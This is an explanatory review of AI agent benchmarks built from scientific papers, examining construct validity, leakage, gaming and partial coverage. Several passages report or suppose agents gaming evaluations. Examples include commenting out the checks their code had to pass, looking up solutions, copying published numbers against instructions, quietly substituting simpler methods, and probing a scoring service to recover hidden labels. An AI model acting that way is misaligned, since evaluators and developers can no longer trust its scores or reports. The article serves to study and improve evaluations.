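# The validity of AI agent benchmarks built from published papers: leakage, gaming and partial coverage

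## How published papers become tests for AI agents

In AI research, a benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Since 2024, several groups have made benchmarks from published scientific papers. They choose a part of the work behind a paper that a program can check, and have an AI system do that part. Papers are appealing sources because they come with a real problem, real data and a peer-reviewed result, so nobody has to invent the task or its answer.

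Leakage, gaming and partial coverage all result from building tests out of published papers and scoring them automatically. A published paper is public, so its text, code and numbers may have been in the training data of the models under test, or an agent may be able to find them with a web search. Automatic scoring works only on answers that fit into a file, and an agent can sometimes improve the file without doing the science. Much of what a paper contributes, such as an explanation, a laboratory experiment or an argument about why a method works, never takes that form. A benchmark's construct validity, meaning how well its scores reflect the ability it was designed to measure, is therefore a separate question.

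### Agents, scaffolds and scores

The systems under test are agents, which are language models that use tools over many steps. An agent runs code, reads files, in some set-ups searches the web, and chooses its next action based on the results. To do this, the model needs software called a scaffold (or harness), which supplies the tools, keeps a memory and runs the loop. Anthropic's guide for engineers, *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, points out that a test of "an agent" is therefore always a test of the model and the scaffold together. In *CORE-Bench*, Siegel, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) adapted the scaffold of AutoGPT, a general-purpose agent, to their benchmark, and it did markedly better with the same underlying models.

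Anthropic also distinguishes the transcript, which is the full record of a run's commands and replies, from the outcome, which is the state of things at the end. A flight-booking agent may report in the transcript that it booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the airline's database holds a reservation. A grader scores the transcript, the outcome or both. It may be a short program that compares the agent's answer with the ground truth (the answers the benchmark's makers hold to be correct) or a second language model with a marking scheme. A grader that looks only at the outcome is cheap to run and consistent, but it doesn't check how the agent got there. It can give the same score to an agent that spent three hours modelling and one that copied the answer, if both produce the same file.

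### Three ways to turn a paper into a task

Designers of paper-based benchmarks differ mainly in how much of the paper they give the agent. CORE-Bench (Siegel and colleagues, Princeton) uses 90 papers in computer science, social science and medicine, and has agents rerun the original code. PaperBench (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), from OpenAI, has agents reproduce the work in 20 machine-learning papers from the text. NatureBench (Wang, Cheng, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) gives agents the problem from each of 90 papers but withholds the paper itself.

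| Benchmark | What the agent receives | What stays hidden or off limits | What the score records |
|---|---|---|---|
| CORE-Bench, hardest level, by Siegel and colleagues | The authors' code and data, with a README file | The output of a successful run | Whether every question about the output has a correct answer |
| PaperBench, by Starace and colleagues | The paper, with clarifications | The authors' code; the marking scheme | The weighted share of requirements met |
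| NatureBench, by Wang and colleagues | A description of the problem, and data | The paper, its method, the test answers | The distance from the paper's best result |

Computational reproduction, or rerunning someone else's code to obtain the same results, can be hard because software libraries have changed since publication or the authors never recorded which versions they used. In CORE-Bench, the agent has to install what the code needs, find the right command, and then find an answer in the results, such as a neural network's test accuracy after a given round of training. Siegel and colleagues ran each paper's code three times to establish the correct answers, so the ground truth is the code's output. They deliberately left aside whether the number printed in the paper is right.

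Full reproduction starts further back. With the paper and a few clarifications from its authors, the agent has to write the entire codebase. Starace and colleagues then run that code on a fresh machine, which lets them tell computed results from results that the agent simply typed in, and a language model marks the submission against requirements that the agent never saw. (The vocabulary in this field is loose. Starace and colleagues speak of replication, while Princeton's *CORE-Bench Hard* page describes that level as the one "most akin to fully reproducing a paper", although the agent there starts with the authors' code in hand.)

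NatureBench lets the agent use any method, rather than having it follow the source paper, and compares its result with the best one in that paper, which the benchmark calls SOTA ("state of the art"). A flawless reproduction would match that result exactly. Wang and colleagues present their design as a step beyond reproduction toward discovery. This claim is larger than those made for the other two benchmarks, and it requires stricter safeguards against leakage.

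### The layout of NatureBench

Wang and colleagues built 90 tasks from a pool of about 5,500 items published in ten Nature-family journals between 2022 and 2025. About 2,500 of the items were research articles, and only about 200 of those met three criteria: the paper's main contribution had to include a machine-learning task, its authors had to claim the best result so far on a measure of quality that a program can compute, and the data had to be public, complete and no larger than 50 gigabytes. Language-model agents did most of the sorting and building, and people confirmed the critical corrections. Trial runs then exposed further faults, and a single audit removed 45 tasks for problems such as missing data, leaked answers or distorted scoring.

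All of the papers come from six journals, and 78 come from three: *Nature Machine Intelligence*, *Nature Methods* and *Nature Computational Science*. The "Nature-family" papers are therefore mostly about computational methods applied to subjects such as proteins, single-cell measurements, molecules and physical systems, and are not a cross-section of natural science.

Each task has a visible part and a hidden part. The agent sees the data, a guide to the data files, and a description of the problem that specifies the metrics and answer format. The evaluator, which is the program that scores submissions, and the correct answers for the test cases are hidden. Nothing in the visible part may reveal the source paper's identity or method. Wang and colleagues let the agent have a file from the original authors only if a solver would need it regardless of method. This rule allows raw measurements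 but excludes preprocessing that is part of the authors' own method and the intermediate results it produced.

The agent then works for up to four hours in a container, an isolated computing environment, with web search disabled and a graphics processor if the task needs one. During the run, it can submit work to a service outside the container, which returns the raw scores, the relative gap to the published result, and the best gap so far. The clock stops while the service works. The agent can usually calculate the published result from the raw score and relative gap of a single submission, even though that result is officially withheld. After the run, a second language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, reads the logs as a validity judge and cancels scores that came from shortcuts.

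A task counts as matched when the agent's result is at least as good as the published one, and as surpassed when it is better by more than 10% of the published value. Wang and colleagues reported in June 2026 that Claude Opus 4.7 led twelve models, matching the published result on 47.8% of tasks (43 of 90) and surpassing it on 17.8% (16 of 90). GPT-5.5 matched 40 tasks. MiniMax-M2.7 ranked last, matching 12 and surpassing one.

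The two leading agents are only three tasks apart, and a second round could plausibly reverse their order. Wang and colleagues' analysis of ten of these agents covers 900 runs, one for each agent and task, whereas Anthropic recommends several trials per task because a model's output varies from run to run. The two leading models also ran in different scaffolds, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex CLI, so the scores compare combinations of model and scaffold. On 22 June 2026, the public *NatureBench* leaderboard listed ten configurations with the same two top figures. The version of the paper with twelve models has the same leader. AI companies have since released stronger models, so the 47.8% applies to the agents of mid-2026.

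### What has to hold for a score to mean something

Siegel and colleagues describe construct validity as how well a test measures real-world performance, and they chose papers with this in mind. For example, they required the code to come with a README file because most papers' code has one in practice. Some of their other filters made the selection less realistic, such as requiring the code to run in under 45 minutes, when a lot of research code takes longer. More generally, construct validity is how well a score reflects the ability a test is meant to measure, whether or not that ability has an everyday use.

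Stated like that, the idea is hard to check. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, broke it into two conditions and wrote the Agentic Benchmark Checklist around them. Task validity holds when an agent can complete the task if and only if it has the target ability. Outcome validity holds when the agent gets a passing result if and only if it has completed the task. Together they form a chain:

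ability ⇔ task completed ⇔ passing result

Each arrow points both ways, so the chain can fail in two directions. A failure from right to left is a false pass, in which an agent without the ability finds a shortcut or the grader accepts a wrong answer. For example, in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs, a faulty repair can pass because the test suite misses the case that still breaks. A failure from left to right is a false failure, in which a capable agent falls short because the task is impossible as set or the grader rejects a correct answer.

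Discussions of cheating tend to focus on false passes, but false failures also matter when a benchmark's scores are low. Wang and colleagues attribute 24.4% of the unsuccessful runs in their ten-agent analysis to too little computing budget or time. Nobody knows how many of those runs would have succeeded if they had been longer. A failure after four hours on one graphics processor is evidence about what an agent can do within those limits, but only weak evidence about whether it could solve the problem with more time or computing power.

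Zhu and colleagues found false passes in the airline portion of τ-bench, where an agent handles customer service. Some customers ask for things the rules forbid, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket, and the agent should recognise this and decline. An agent that does nothing and returns empty replies passed 38% of the tasks, because an empty reply to one of these forbidden requests counted as a success. An agent built on GPT-4o, which conversed with the customers and looked things up, passed 35%.

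They classify the case under task validity because an agent with no knowledge of ticketing rules could pass. It could also fall under outcome validity. If the task is to recognize that a request breaks the rules and then refuse it, the silent agent passed without completing the task. Which label fits depends on how the task is worded, and benchmark makers do not always word it precisely enough to tell. Imprecise wording also matters for tasks built from papers. "Predict which genes are involved in cancer", "devise a method for predicting them" and "reach the number in the paper" are different tasks, and a single file of predictions may complete the third without addressing the second.

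### Leakage, gaming and coverage on a single task

The cancer example comes from a method for identifying cancer genes that Su and colleagues published in *Nature Biomedical Engineering* in 2025. Wang and colleagues made a NatureBench task from it. The agent receives eight biological networks in which each node has 64 numbers summarising several kinds of biological measurement. Some nodes are also labelled as cancer genes or not, and the agent has to score the unlabelled test nodes. The evaluator computes the area under the precision-recall curve, which is high when the true cancer genes rank near the top with few false alarms among them.

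On this task, Claude Opus 4.7 trained graph neural networks, which combine a node's own features with those of its neighbours, and averaged the predictions of many such models. Its first submission fell 1.7% short of the published result. After six submissions, it beat that result by 17.7% on average across the task's eight networks, though it remained slightly below it on one. The judge accepted the run because trained models had produced the predictions.

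Suppose instead that the agent had come across the labels of the test genes. The makers might have left them in a file in the container by mistake, or the model might have read Su and colleagues' published data during training and retained some of it. Both are leakage, meaning that information the test was meant to withhold reaches the agent. The first is run-time leakage and the second is training leakage. Neither requires anyone to have acted improperly. If a data file named its genes, a model that had read a lot of biology could label the well-known ones without using the network, and it is not obvious whether that should count as leakage.

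Gaming means raising the score by any means other than the work the task is supposed to require, and it needs no secret information. For example, the agent could build one mediocre model, submit two hundred random variations of it, and keep whichever scored best. The reported score would go up even though the model had learned nothing more about cancer genes.

Partial coverage is a problem even when the agent's run is entirely honest. Su and colleagues call their identification of cancer genes "interpretable" in their paper's title, so their contribution includes some explanation of why a gene stands out. NatureBench scores only the ranking, because Wang and colleagues admit only measures of quality at the filtering stage and exclude interpretability, speed and cost. The agent solved the core task, which is the paper's central quantitative problem scored on its own. It beat the published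 result by a clear margin, but received no score for interpretability. Wang and colleagues call the run a genuine success but note that the agent proposed no new method for finding cancer genes.

In the checklist's terms, leakage lets an agent complete a task without the ability the task is meant to test, while gaming usually lets it pass without completing the task. Narrow coverage does neither, and becomes an error only when somebody reports a score on the core task as a score on the whole paper. Each problem needs a different fix. Leakage can be addressed by blocking the source of the leak or replacing the task, gaming by improving the grader or rejecting individual runs, and narrow coverage by broadening the task or claiming less in the abstract.

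Hamin and Edelman draw a similar line in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*. They work at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a United States government body that tests AI models, and they searched its past transcripts for cheating. They group the cases into solution contamination, such as agents looking up a more recent version of the code on GitHub during a software-repair benchmark, and grader gaming, such as an agent commenting out the checks its program was supposed to pass. They define cheating as a model exploiting a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how evaluators have implemented it. Remembered answers don't fit this definition well, because a model that recalls a result from training may exploit nothing during the test. Partial coverage falls outside the definition.

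Leakage and gaming sometimes overlap. On the cancer task, an agent could move one gene up its ranking, resubmit, and see whether the score rose, recovering the hidden labels a few at a time. The agent would be gaming the scoring service, and the labels would leak through the scores even if the answer file itself were perfectly sealed.

### When a file is an input and when it is a leak

What counts as leakage depends on what the score is meant to show. A paper's method section is the assignment in PaperBench, but in NatureBench it would reveal what the agent is supposed to find. Similarly, CORE-Bench provides the paper's original code as starting material, while PaperBench, which tests whether an agent can write such code from scratch, forbids it. Even finished output can be legitimate. At CORE-Bench's easiest level, the agent receives the complete output of a successful run and only has to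 find the right figures in it, but at the hardest level that output would answer the questions outright.

Whether a file or a model's training data counts as contaminated depends on what the benchmark score is meant to show. PaperBench gives the model the paper's text, so having trained on that text gives it little unfair advantage. If the model has trained on the paper's code, its PaperBench score is suspect. When a NatureBench score is used to claim that a model can make discoveries, training on either the text or the code is a problem.

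Wang and colleagues also ran their tasks in what they call reproduce mode, which they used to check the packages. In this mode, the agent also received the source paper and was told to follow its method faithfully. Scores were lower with the paper than without it. Claude Opus 4.6 came within 5% of the published result, or beat it, on 41 tasks without the paper and on 30 with it; for DeepSeek-V4-Pro the counts were 29 and 21. Wang and colleagues attribute the drop mainly to the heavier training and more complicated software that faithful reproduction requires. A leaked paper could still help an agent in the main test, where it would be free to borrow the one useful idea and skip the more demanding parts of the method. But the results are evidence against treating reproduction as easier than discovery, since under the same four-hour limit these two agents got close to the published result more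 often with their own methods than when told to follow the paper's.

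## What a full reproduction measures and what it costs

PaperBench tests whether an agent can rebuild a paper by its own method, rather than match its result by any method, and scores the rebuilding item by item. Starace and colleagues chose 20 papers from the Spotlights and Orals of the 2024 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). They wanted experiments that an agent could rebuild from the text on one machine, so they excluded pure theory and work that needed several networked computers, closed models such as GPT-4, or new data from people. They approached 42 authors, and 20 agreed to help write the marking schemes.

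### The rubric

Each marking scheme, or rubric, is a tree of requirements. The root is reproducing the whole paper, and the main branches are its separate contributions. Two engineers drafted each tree and one of the paper's authors corrected it, which took several weeks per paper. They kept splitting requirements until an expert who knew the paper could check each one in under 15 minutes. The 20 trees end in 8,316 of these small requirements, or leaves, with between 69 and 1,963 per tree.

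Leaves come in three types. A Code Development leaf covers whether the source code appears to implement something correctly. An Execution leaf covers whether a particular step ran. A Result Match leaf covers whether the output shows a finding from the paper. The finding may be a pattern rather than an exact number, for example that removing one component lowers the score in every set-up.

The grader marks each leaf 1 or 0. Every branch then receives the weighted average of the items below it:

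S(branch) = (w₁S₁ + w₂S₂ + …) ÷ (w₁ + w₂ + …)

The weights reflect how much an item matters to the paper, regardless of how hard it is. An invented rubric with two branches shows how the marks add up:

| Requirement | Type | Weight | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| **The method** | branch | 2 | (1 + 1) ÷ 2 = 1.00 |
| The model is in the code | Code Development | 1 | 1 |
| The training procedure is in the code | Code Development | 1 | 1 |
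| **The main experiment** | branch | 3 | (1 + 1 + 0) ÷ 4 = 0.50 |
| The evaluation is in the code | Code Development | 1 | 1 |
| The evaluation runs and records scores | Execution | 1 | 1 |
| The new method beats the old one, as in the paper | Result Match | 2 | 0 |

The root score is (2 × 1.00 + 3 × 0.50) ÷ 5 = 0.70, so this submission earns 70% without reproducing the paper's finding. If the evaluation had crashed, the submission would still have earned 55%.

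Starace and colleagues deliberately included leaves other than Result Match in their rubrics. A rubric made only of Result Match leaves would be a purer test of reproduction, but nearly every agent would score close to zero, so the scores would not show gradual progress. In the actual rubrics, 566 of the 8,316 leaves (about 7%) are Result Match, though their share of the weight may differ.

### Rerunning the code and checking the grader

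The agent submits a code repository with a script that runs every experiment. The script then runs again on a machine with one graphics processor, for up to 12 hours. The agents' scripts finished in 5.5 minutes on average, which suggests that most attempted only a small part of the experiments.

Grading one submission by hand takes an expert tens of hours, so a language model, OpenAI's o3-mini, does the grading. It marks each leaf separately after reading the paper, the requirement and the files that look most relevant. It reads the source code for Code Development leaves, while for Result Match leaves it reads the script, the log and the files that the rerun produced, but not the rest of the source code.

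To check this grader, Starace and colleagues had experts mark partial reproductions of five papers leaf by leaf, then compared the experts' marks with the grader's. The grader reached an F1 score of 0.83, while random marking gets 0.49. (F1 falls when the grader passes leaves it should fail or fails leaves it should pass, and a perfect grader scores 1.) Agreement was best on Result Match leaves, at 0.94, and worst on Code Development leaves, at 0.72, where agents have earned most of their credit.

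### The scores of April 2025

Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in its October 2024 version, scored highest at 21.0%. OpenAI's o1 scored 13.2%, and the four other models scored 6% or less. By leaf type, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 35.4% on Code Development, 1.8% on Execution and 0.7% on Result Match. Its overall score therefore mostly reflects plausible code, not a fifth of each paper reproduced, since it reproduced almost none of the findings.

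The ranking also depended on the scaffold. Most models stopped early, claiming to have finished or to have hit a problem they couldn't solve. When Starace and colleagues removed the option to stop and told the agents to work in small steps, o1 rose to 24.4% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell to 16.1%.

The human comparison involved eight people who had or were studying for a PhD in machine learning. Three people attempted each of four papers, and only the best attempt on each continued after a week. On three of the papers, the best attempts averaged 41.4% after 48 hours of work, against 26.6% for o1. The agent led for the first several hours, but its score barely changed after the first hour, and the humans overtook it after about a day. The comparison somewhat favors the humans, because their score is from the best of three attempts, while o1's is an average over repeated runs. The humans could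 also use AI assistants. Even so, they scored only 8.9% on Result Match, so the agents' near-zero scores partly reflect how much the test requires in the time allowed.

A 12-hour run of o1 on one paper cost about $400, and grading it cost another $66, so one attempt at each of the 20 papers came to roughly $9,300. Single attempts are not very informative because scores vary a lot between runs. On one paper, o1 scored 45%, 23% and 10% in three tries with the same scaffold. Three attempts per paper, as in the main experiment, would cost about $28,000 at these rates.

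### Grading the code without running it

PaperBench Code-Dev, the cheaper version, skips the rerun and grades only the Code Development leaves, so it requires no graphics processor. Grading costs about $10 per paper. On the invented rubric above, the submission would score 100% even if its evaluation crashed.

For o1, Starace and colleagues found a correlation of 0.48 between scores on Code-Dev and on the full test. Squaring the correlation shows that one score accounts for about 23% of the variation in the other. They call the relationship weak and recommend Code-Dev only as a noisy first indication. Code-Dev scores also depend entirely on the type of leaf that the grader marks least reliably.

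Later work has used Code-Dev anyway. *What Makes AI Research Replicable?* (2025) cites the cost and high variance of PaperBench and reports Code-Dev scores on the official subset of five papers. The best configuration combined the model DeepSeek-R1 with PaperCoder, a system for turning papers into code, and scored 52.2%. With a library of working code taken from related papers, it reached 60.3%. These figures can't be compared with the 21.0% to show progress, because they come from a quarter of the papers, take the best of three runs, and include credit for code that nobody ran. In April 2025, o1 had already scored 43.4% on all 20 papers of Code-Dev and 24.4% on the full test. None of these scores is a good estimate of how an agent of late 2026 would do on the full test.

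### Designs that supply more of the work

Paper-based benchmarks differ in how much of the original work they give the agent, and CORE-Bench is among those that give the most. Its 270 tasks come at three levels of difficulty. At the middle level, the agent gets a Dockerfile, which contains instructions for rebuilding the software environment. If an answer varies between runs, it counts as correct when it falls within the range that Siegel and colleagues would expect from another run, based on three runs of their own.

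In 2024, their best agent, built on GPT-4o, passed 60% of the easiest tasks, 58% of the middle ones and 21% of the hardest. Most of the drop between levels comes from having to set up the software and find the right command. But the agent also failed 40% of the easiest tasks, which only required finding the right figures in finished output. The 21% is not directly comparable with PaperBench's 21.0%, because it is the share of tasks passed, with no partial credit. Each task also cost far less than in PaperBench, with spending capped at $4. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) lists Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score on the 45 test papers as 35.6%, at a cost of $73. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), one agent scored 100% on a corrected version of the benchmark.

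In *From Reproduction to Replication*, Kim, Wilf and colleagues (2025) built AutoExperiment, a benchmark whose tasks fall between rerunning code and rewriting it. They took four machine-learning papers whose results other researchers had already reproduced, and picked 85 functions (self-contained blocks of code, averaging 26 lines) that the experiments needed. The agent receives the paper without its numerical results, the code with some functions missing, and the command that runs the experiment. It passes if all its results are within 5% of those from the original code.

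With one function missing, the best agent passed 36.5% of the time. With two missing, the best pass rate was 9.6%, and with five missing, most models had pass rates close to zero. Kim and colleagues present the drop as evidence that frontier models struggle as the task approaches full reproduction, but much of it may arise simply because an agent has to get every missing function right. An agent with an independent 36.5% chance of getting each function right would get two right about 13% of the time.

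They also tested whether having the paper mattered. GPT-4o passed 35.3% of the one-function tasks with the paper and 34.1% without it, a small difference because the surrounding code often showed what the missing function had to do. With four functions missing, agents without the paper failed completely. Passing the easier tasks is therefore evidence that an agent can complete code, but only weak evidence that it can implement an idea from its description.

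### Reproduction in the natural sciences

*ReplicationBench* (Ye, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) extends the from-scratch design to astrophysics, where much of the work is computational and the data are often public. It splits 20 papers into 111 tasks, most of them written by an author of the original paper. One of the easiest tasks is to count the stars in a catalogue that meet four conditions. One of the hardest, which might take an expert weeks, is to write a program that calculates gravitational forces between particles and measure its error.

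The agent submits numbers, and the benchmark checks whether each falls within a tolerance that the paper's author set, rather than using a rubric. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, averaged 22%, although the abstract puts every model under 20%. Counting only its best attempt at each paper would have raised that to 39%, so the agent could do more of the work than it did reliably. Experts who read the records found agents giving up early or replacing the paper's method with a simpler one. They noted that some of these substitutions would not be obvious to a non-expert.

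*Can Coding Agents Reproduce Findings in Computational Materials Science?* (Huang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) presents AutoMat, a benchmark of 85 claims from ten papers in that field. The agent receives a claim and the paper, sometimes with code or data, and has to produce evidence for or against the claim. A second agent compares this work with a hidden procedure that experts wrote, and gives the run an overall score from 1 to 5. It also scores five aspects separately, including faithfulness to the method, competence in running it and accuracy of the result. A run succeeds if its overall score is 4 or more. The best of five set-ups succeeded on 53% of claims, and agents did worst when they had to reconstruct the procedure from the paper's text alone.

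*Collider-Bench* (2026) bases each task on one published search for new particles at the Large Hadron Collider. The agent rebuilds the simulation and the rules for selecting collisions, then predicts how many events a hypothetical particle would produce. A language model outside the agent's working environment audits the agent's files. According to the summary in *AI Agents Can Already Autonomously Perform Experimental High Energy Physics* (2026), no agent reliably beat a baseline that involved a physicist.

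| Benchmark | What the agent starts with | What a pass or good score shows |
|---|---|---|
| CORE-Bench, hardest level, by Siegel and colleagues | Working code and data | It can get the code running and find the right output |
| AutoExperiment, by Kim and colleagues | Code with gaps; the paper without its numbers | It can fill the gaps well enough to recover the original results |
| ReplicationBench, by Ye and colleagues | Data; the paper with its answers masked | It obtained a correct number, by whatever route |
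| AutoMat, by Huang and colleagues | A claim and the paper, sometimes with code or data | An evaluator found both the procedure and the evidence largely sound |
| *Collider-Bench* | A search paper and a particle model to simulate | Its simulation predicts event counts close to the reference |
| PaperBench, by Starace and colleagues | The paper, with clarifications | It met a weighted share of requirements; there is no pass mark |

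### Is full reproduction the more valid test?

The argument for full reproduction is that it tests every step. The agent has to read the paper, work out any missing details, write the code, run it and obtain the finding. Testing only one step can be misleading about the rest. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did fairly well on PaperBench's code requirements but scored almost nothing for running the code. A test of whether an agent can rebuild a paper unaided has to leave all of the work to the agent.

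The first difficulty is cost, which limits how many papers a benchmark can include. PaperBench and ReplicationBench have 20 papers each, AutoMat draws on ten and AutoExperiment on four. Starace and colleagues reply that PaperBench's rubrics test thousands of individual requirements. This makes the score for a given paper more precise, but the requirements within a paper depend on each other, and an agent could fail hundreds of Execution requirements because one library didn't install. PaperBench still has a sample of only 20 for predicting how an agent would do on another paper. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's average ranged from 5% on one paper to 41% on another, so a different 20 could have produced a noticeably different overall score.

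The grading also depends on judgement. Someone has to decide which parts of a paper matter and how much, and Starace and colleagues concede that other rubrics would be no less valid than theirs. A model then has to decide whether unfamiliar code is correct. Huang and colleagues checked their evaluator against experts on 40 runs and found substantial agreement (a weighted kappa of 0.69, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), but one score in five was still more than a point away from the expert's. Ye and colleagues avoid these judgements by scoring only final numbers. However, a correct number doesn't show how the agent got it, and an agent that makes one small mistake at the end of a long calculation gets nothing for that task.

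Scoring agents on whether they match a paper's numbers is especially risky when the paper they are given contains those numbers. Ye and colleagues mask the relevant values in the text. When they left them in, some agents raised their scores by 15 to 20% or more by copying them, often after several failed attempts at the calculation and against their instructions. Kim and colleagues also remove the numbers. PaperBench leaves them in the paper and relies on rerunning the agent's code, which catches results that the agent typed into a file. A script that wrote out the printed values during the rerun might still get past a grader who checks the outputs without the source code, and Starace and colleagues say they can't rule out loopholes. However, agents' Result Match scores were so close to zero that copying cannot have added much to the 2025 results.

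Grading the agent's method as well as its numerical result gives better protection. In AutoMat, the evaluator has to look at the method because the claim given to the agent already states the expected finding. This approach only works if an expert writes out the correct procedure for every claim and the evaluator can apply it sensibly, so it brings back the expense and judgement that numerical scoring was meant to remove. It could also penalise an agent that supports the claim by a different but sound method.

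Some papers do not reproduce even when their code and data are available. Siegel and colleagues collected earlier studies of papers with available code and data, and the failures ranged from 3 of 17 medical papers to 39 of 41 geoscience papers. An agent that faithfully follows a faulty paper will miss the published number, and a grader would count this as the agent's failure. To avoid this, benchmark makers mostly choose papers that they know or expect to reproduce. This makes the scoring fair, but the scores then apply to an unusually reproducible part of the literature. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) makes this criticism of CORE-Bench, which took its papers from a website that hosts ready-to-run code. It suggests REPRO-Bench as an alternative. That benchmark deliberately includes social-science papers that reproduce badly, and the agent has to rate how well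 the findings hold up, which is closer to what an agent would do when checking the literature.

The last objection is that faithful reproduction hardly tests the agent's own choices, because the paper already sets the question, the method and the experiments. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmark does not measure whether an agent can design research. Siegel and colleagues answer that reproducing existing work is a necessary step towards agents that do new work. That is plausible for people, who usually learn a field by rebuilding parts of it, but NatureBench's reproduction runs give some reason to doubt it for agents, since two agents got close to the published result more often with their own methods. A high score on a full reproduction would be a good reason to give an agent a published method to implement, but much weaker evidence that it could have chosen a good method given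 only the problem.

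## Testing a paper's core task instead of the whole paper

A benchmark can test whether an agent chooses a good method by giving it a paper's problem and withholding the paper's solution. NatureBench does this with 90 papers, far more than PaperBench or ReplicationBench. It can include so many because it scores only each paper's core task. The meaning of a high score depends on what the NatureBench team left out of each paper and how the agents solved the core task.

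### From a paper to a core task

The pipeline behind NatureBench reduces each paper to a record with up to five entries. A language-model agent drafts the record while filtering the papers, and later stages correct it. For a 2022 paper by Chen and Jung on predicting the products of organic reactions, the record would look roughly like this:

| Entry | Reaction-prediction task |
|---|---|
| Core algorithm | A graph neural network that applies templates for local changes in chemical bonds |
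| Dataset | USPTO-480k, a large collection of organic reactions |
| Metric | The share of reactions whose main product the top-ranked answer gets exactly right |
| Published score | 0.908 |
| Baseline (optional) | 0.887, from a model that treats the reaction as a translation problem |

The agent under test has to devise its own replacement for the core algorithm. The relative gap doesn't depend on the baseline, so an agent that scored 0.90 on this task would beat the baseline but still fail to match the paper.

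A paper has to pass three filters to become a task. One of them, the task filter, requires a main contribution that can stand alone as a machine-learning problem. The contribution can be a new algorithm, a new way of posing a scientific question as a machine-learning problem, or an established method adapted to a new field. The filter excludes laboratory studies, pure theory, hardware, and papers that use machine learning only as a supporting tool.

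The evaluation filter requires the paper to claim the best result so far on a measure of quality. A program must be able to compute this measure the same way every time, without human judgement, outside services or any component of the paper's own algorithm. The data filter requires the exact version of the data used in the paper to be available to anyone without applying for access. The data must also divide into parts for developing and testing a method, with the test answers separable from the inputs. One complete test set is enough, even if the paper reported results on many.

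After filtering, another automated check looked for accepted papers that should have been rejected. It did not re-examine rejected papers, so any that the filters had wrongly rejected stayed out.

### What the selection leaves out

| Step | What remained |
|---|---|
| Everything collected from ten journals, 2022–2025 | about 5,500 items |
| Research articles only | about 2,500 |
| After the three filters | about 200 |
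| After downloading and checking the data | about 180 |
| After building the task packages | about 160 |
| After trial runs and an audit | 90 |

The filters removed about 92% of the research articles. Missing data and faulty task packages caused the later losses, which therefore depended less on the kind of science. Fewer than 4% of the research articles became tasks.

The task filter removes experiments, theory and instrument-building. It also removes papers in which researchers train a model only as a step towards a finding about cells or materials, which are common in the natural sciences. The evaluation filter removes papers whose main claim is that a method is faster, cheaper or easier to understand. The data filter removes work that uses restricted data, which probably includes a lot of clinical research, or any dataset larger than 50 gigabytes.

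By elimination, the four journals with no tasks in the final set appear to be *Nature Materials*, *Nature Energy*, *Nature Genetics* and *Nature Neuroscience*. More than half of the tasks concern cells or proteins, with 31 using large-scale measurements of the molecules in cells and 16 covering protein biology. Another 14 are in biomedical modelling, 13 in physical modelling, 11 in molecular design and five in the benchmark's "relational reasoning" category.

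The selected papers already resembled machine-learning competitions, with a public dataset, a metric and a best score to beat. They are a reasonable set to test agents on, but it would be misleading to report the top match rate as "47.8% of Nature-family papers".

### The argument for scoring a slice

The *NatureBench* paper describes its partial coverage as unavoidable and reasonable. Its argument runs as follows:

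1. The parts left out cannot be turned into structured data and scored automatically, or they exceed the data limit.
2. What remains is the paper's core quantitative problem.
3. The evaluator scores that problem correctly.
4. The match and surpass rates are therefore valid measures of performance on that slice of the paper.

The team says that the two rates measure performance on the slice, not on the whole paper. This modest conclusion makes the argument much easier to defend, though some of its premises are stronger than others.

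A program could have scored some of the omitted parts. The evaluator computes several metrics for most tasks and reports them to the agent, but the relative gap uses only one for each test set. Using one metric is sensible because it gives a single number that can be compared across very different tasks, but NatureBench could have used more. It also leaves out speed and cost by choice, although both are easy to measure. A program would struggle more to score interpretability.

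The data limit is also a practical decision. For medium-sized collections, the pipeline downloads test sets one at a time, starting with those behind the paper's main results, and stops at a cap. This order makes the main results more likely to be included, but a group with more storage would have included more of each paper.

The part of a paper that remains may not be its core. Language-model agents made most of the decisions about what to keep, whereas other benchmarks have relied more on specialists. Nine senior PhD students and professors validated the 102 tasks in *ScienceAgentBench*, which were drawn from 44 publications. Ye and colleagues had researchers who wrote the original astrophysics papers evaluate the agents' runs. An author can say whether accuracy was a method's purpose or only a requirement for it to be taken seriously.

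The choice of core task is probably right for many of the 90 papers, because most of them adapt an established method to a new scientific setting, and predictive accuracy is the natural test of such an adaptation. The choice is more doubtful when a method has several aims. *NatureBench* notes that an agent can then exceed the published value on the one scored metric without attempting the method's other objectives.

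Each package went through 36 automated checks, one of which submits the correct answers as if they were an agent's predictions and confirms that the evaluator gives a near-perfect score. The team also ran the evaluator on any outputs released with the original paper and compared the scores with the published values. This comparison is good evidence because it tests both the evaluator and the published score that agents have to reach. For tasks without released outputs, much of the evidence comes from trial runs.

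If these premises hold, the conclusion follows for agents working under the benchmark's limits on time and hardware. It still does not establish whether good performance on the core task amounts to discovery.

### What happened when agents had to follow the paper

In the first trial runs, Claude Opus 4.6 attempted every task under the normal rules. The team repaired or dropped tasks that these runs showed to be faulty, such as one whose target was just a formula applied to the inputs. They then ran Claude Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro in reproduce mode, which gave the models the source paper to follow. For each run, they checked whether the package supported the paper's approach, regardless of the score. After human review, they dropped 45 tasks and made minor repairs to 17 others.

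These numbers imply that about 135 tasks entered the reproduction audit and that 62 of them, or 46%, had some defect. Every audited task had already passed the automated checks and the first round of repairs. Without the audit, a third of the benchmark would have consisted of tasks that the team judged unusable, and pipelines that turn papers into tasks automatically risk the same problem if they skip this step.

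On the final 90 tasks, the two models did worse with the paper than without it:

| Result | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Within 5% of the published result or better, free choice of method | 41 | 29 |
| Within 5% or better, following the paper | 30 | 21 |
| Between 5% and 20% short, following the paper | 16 | 13 |

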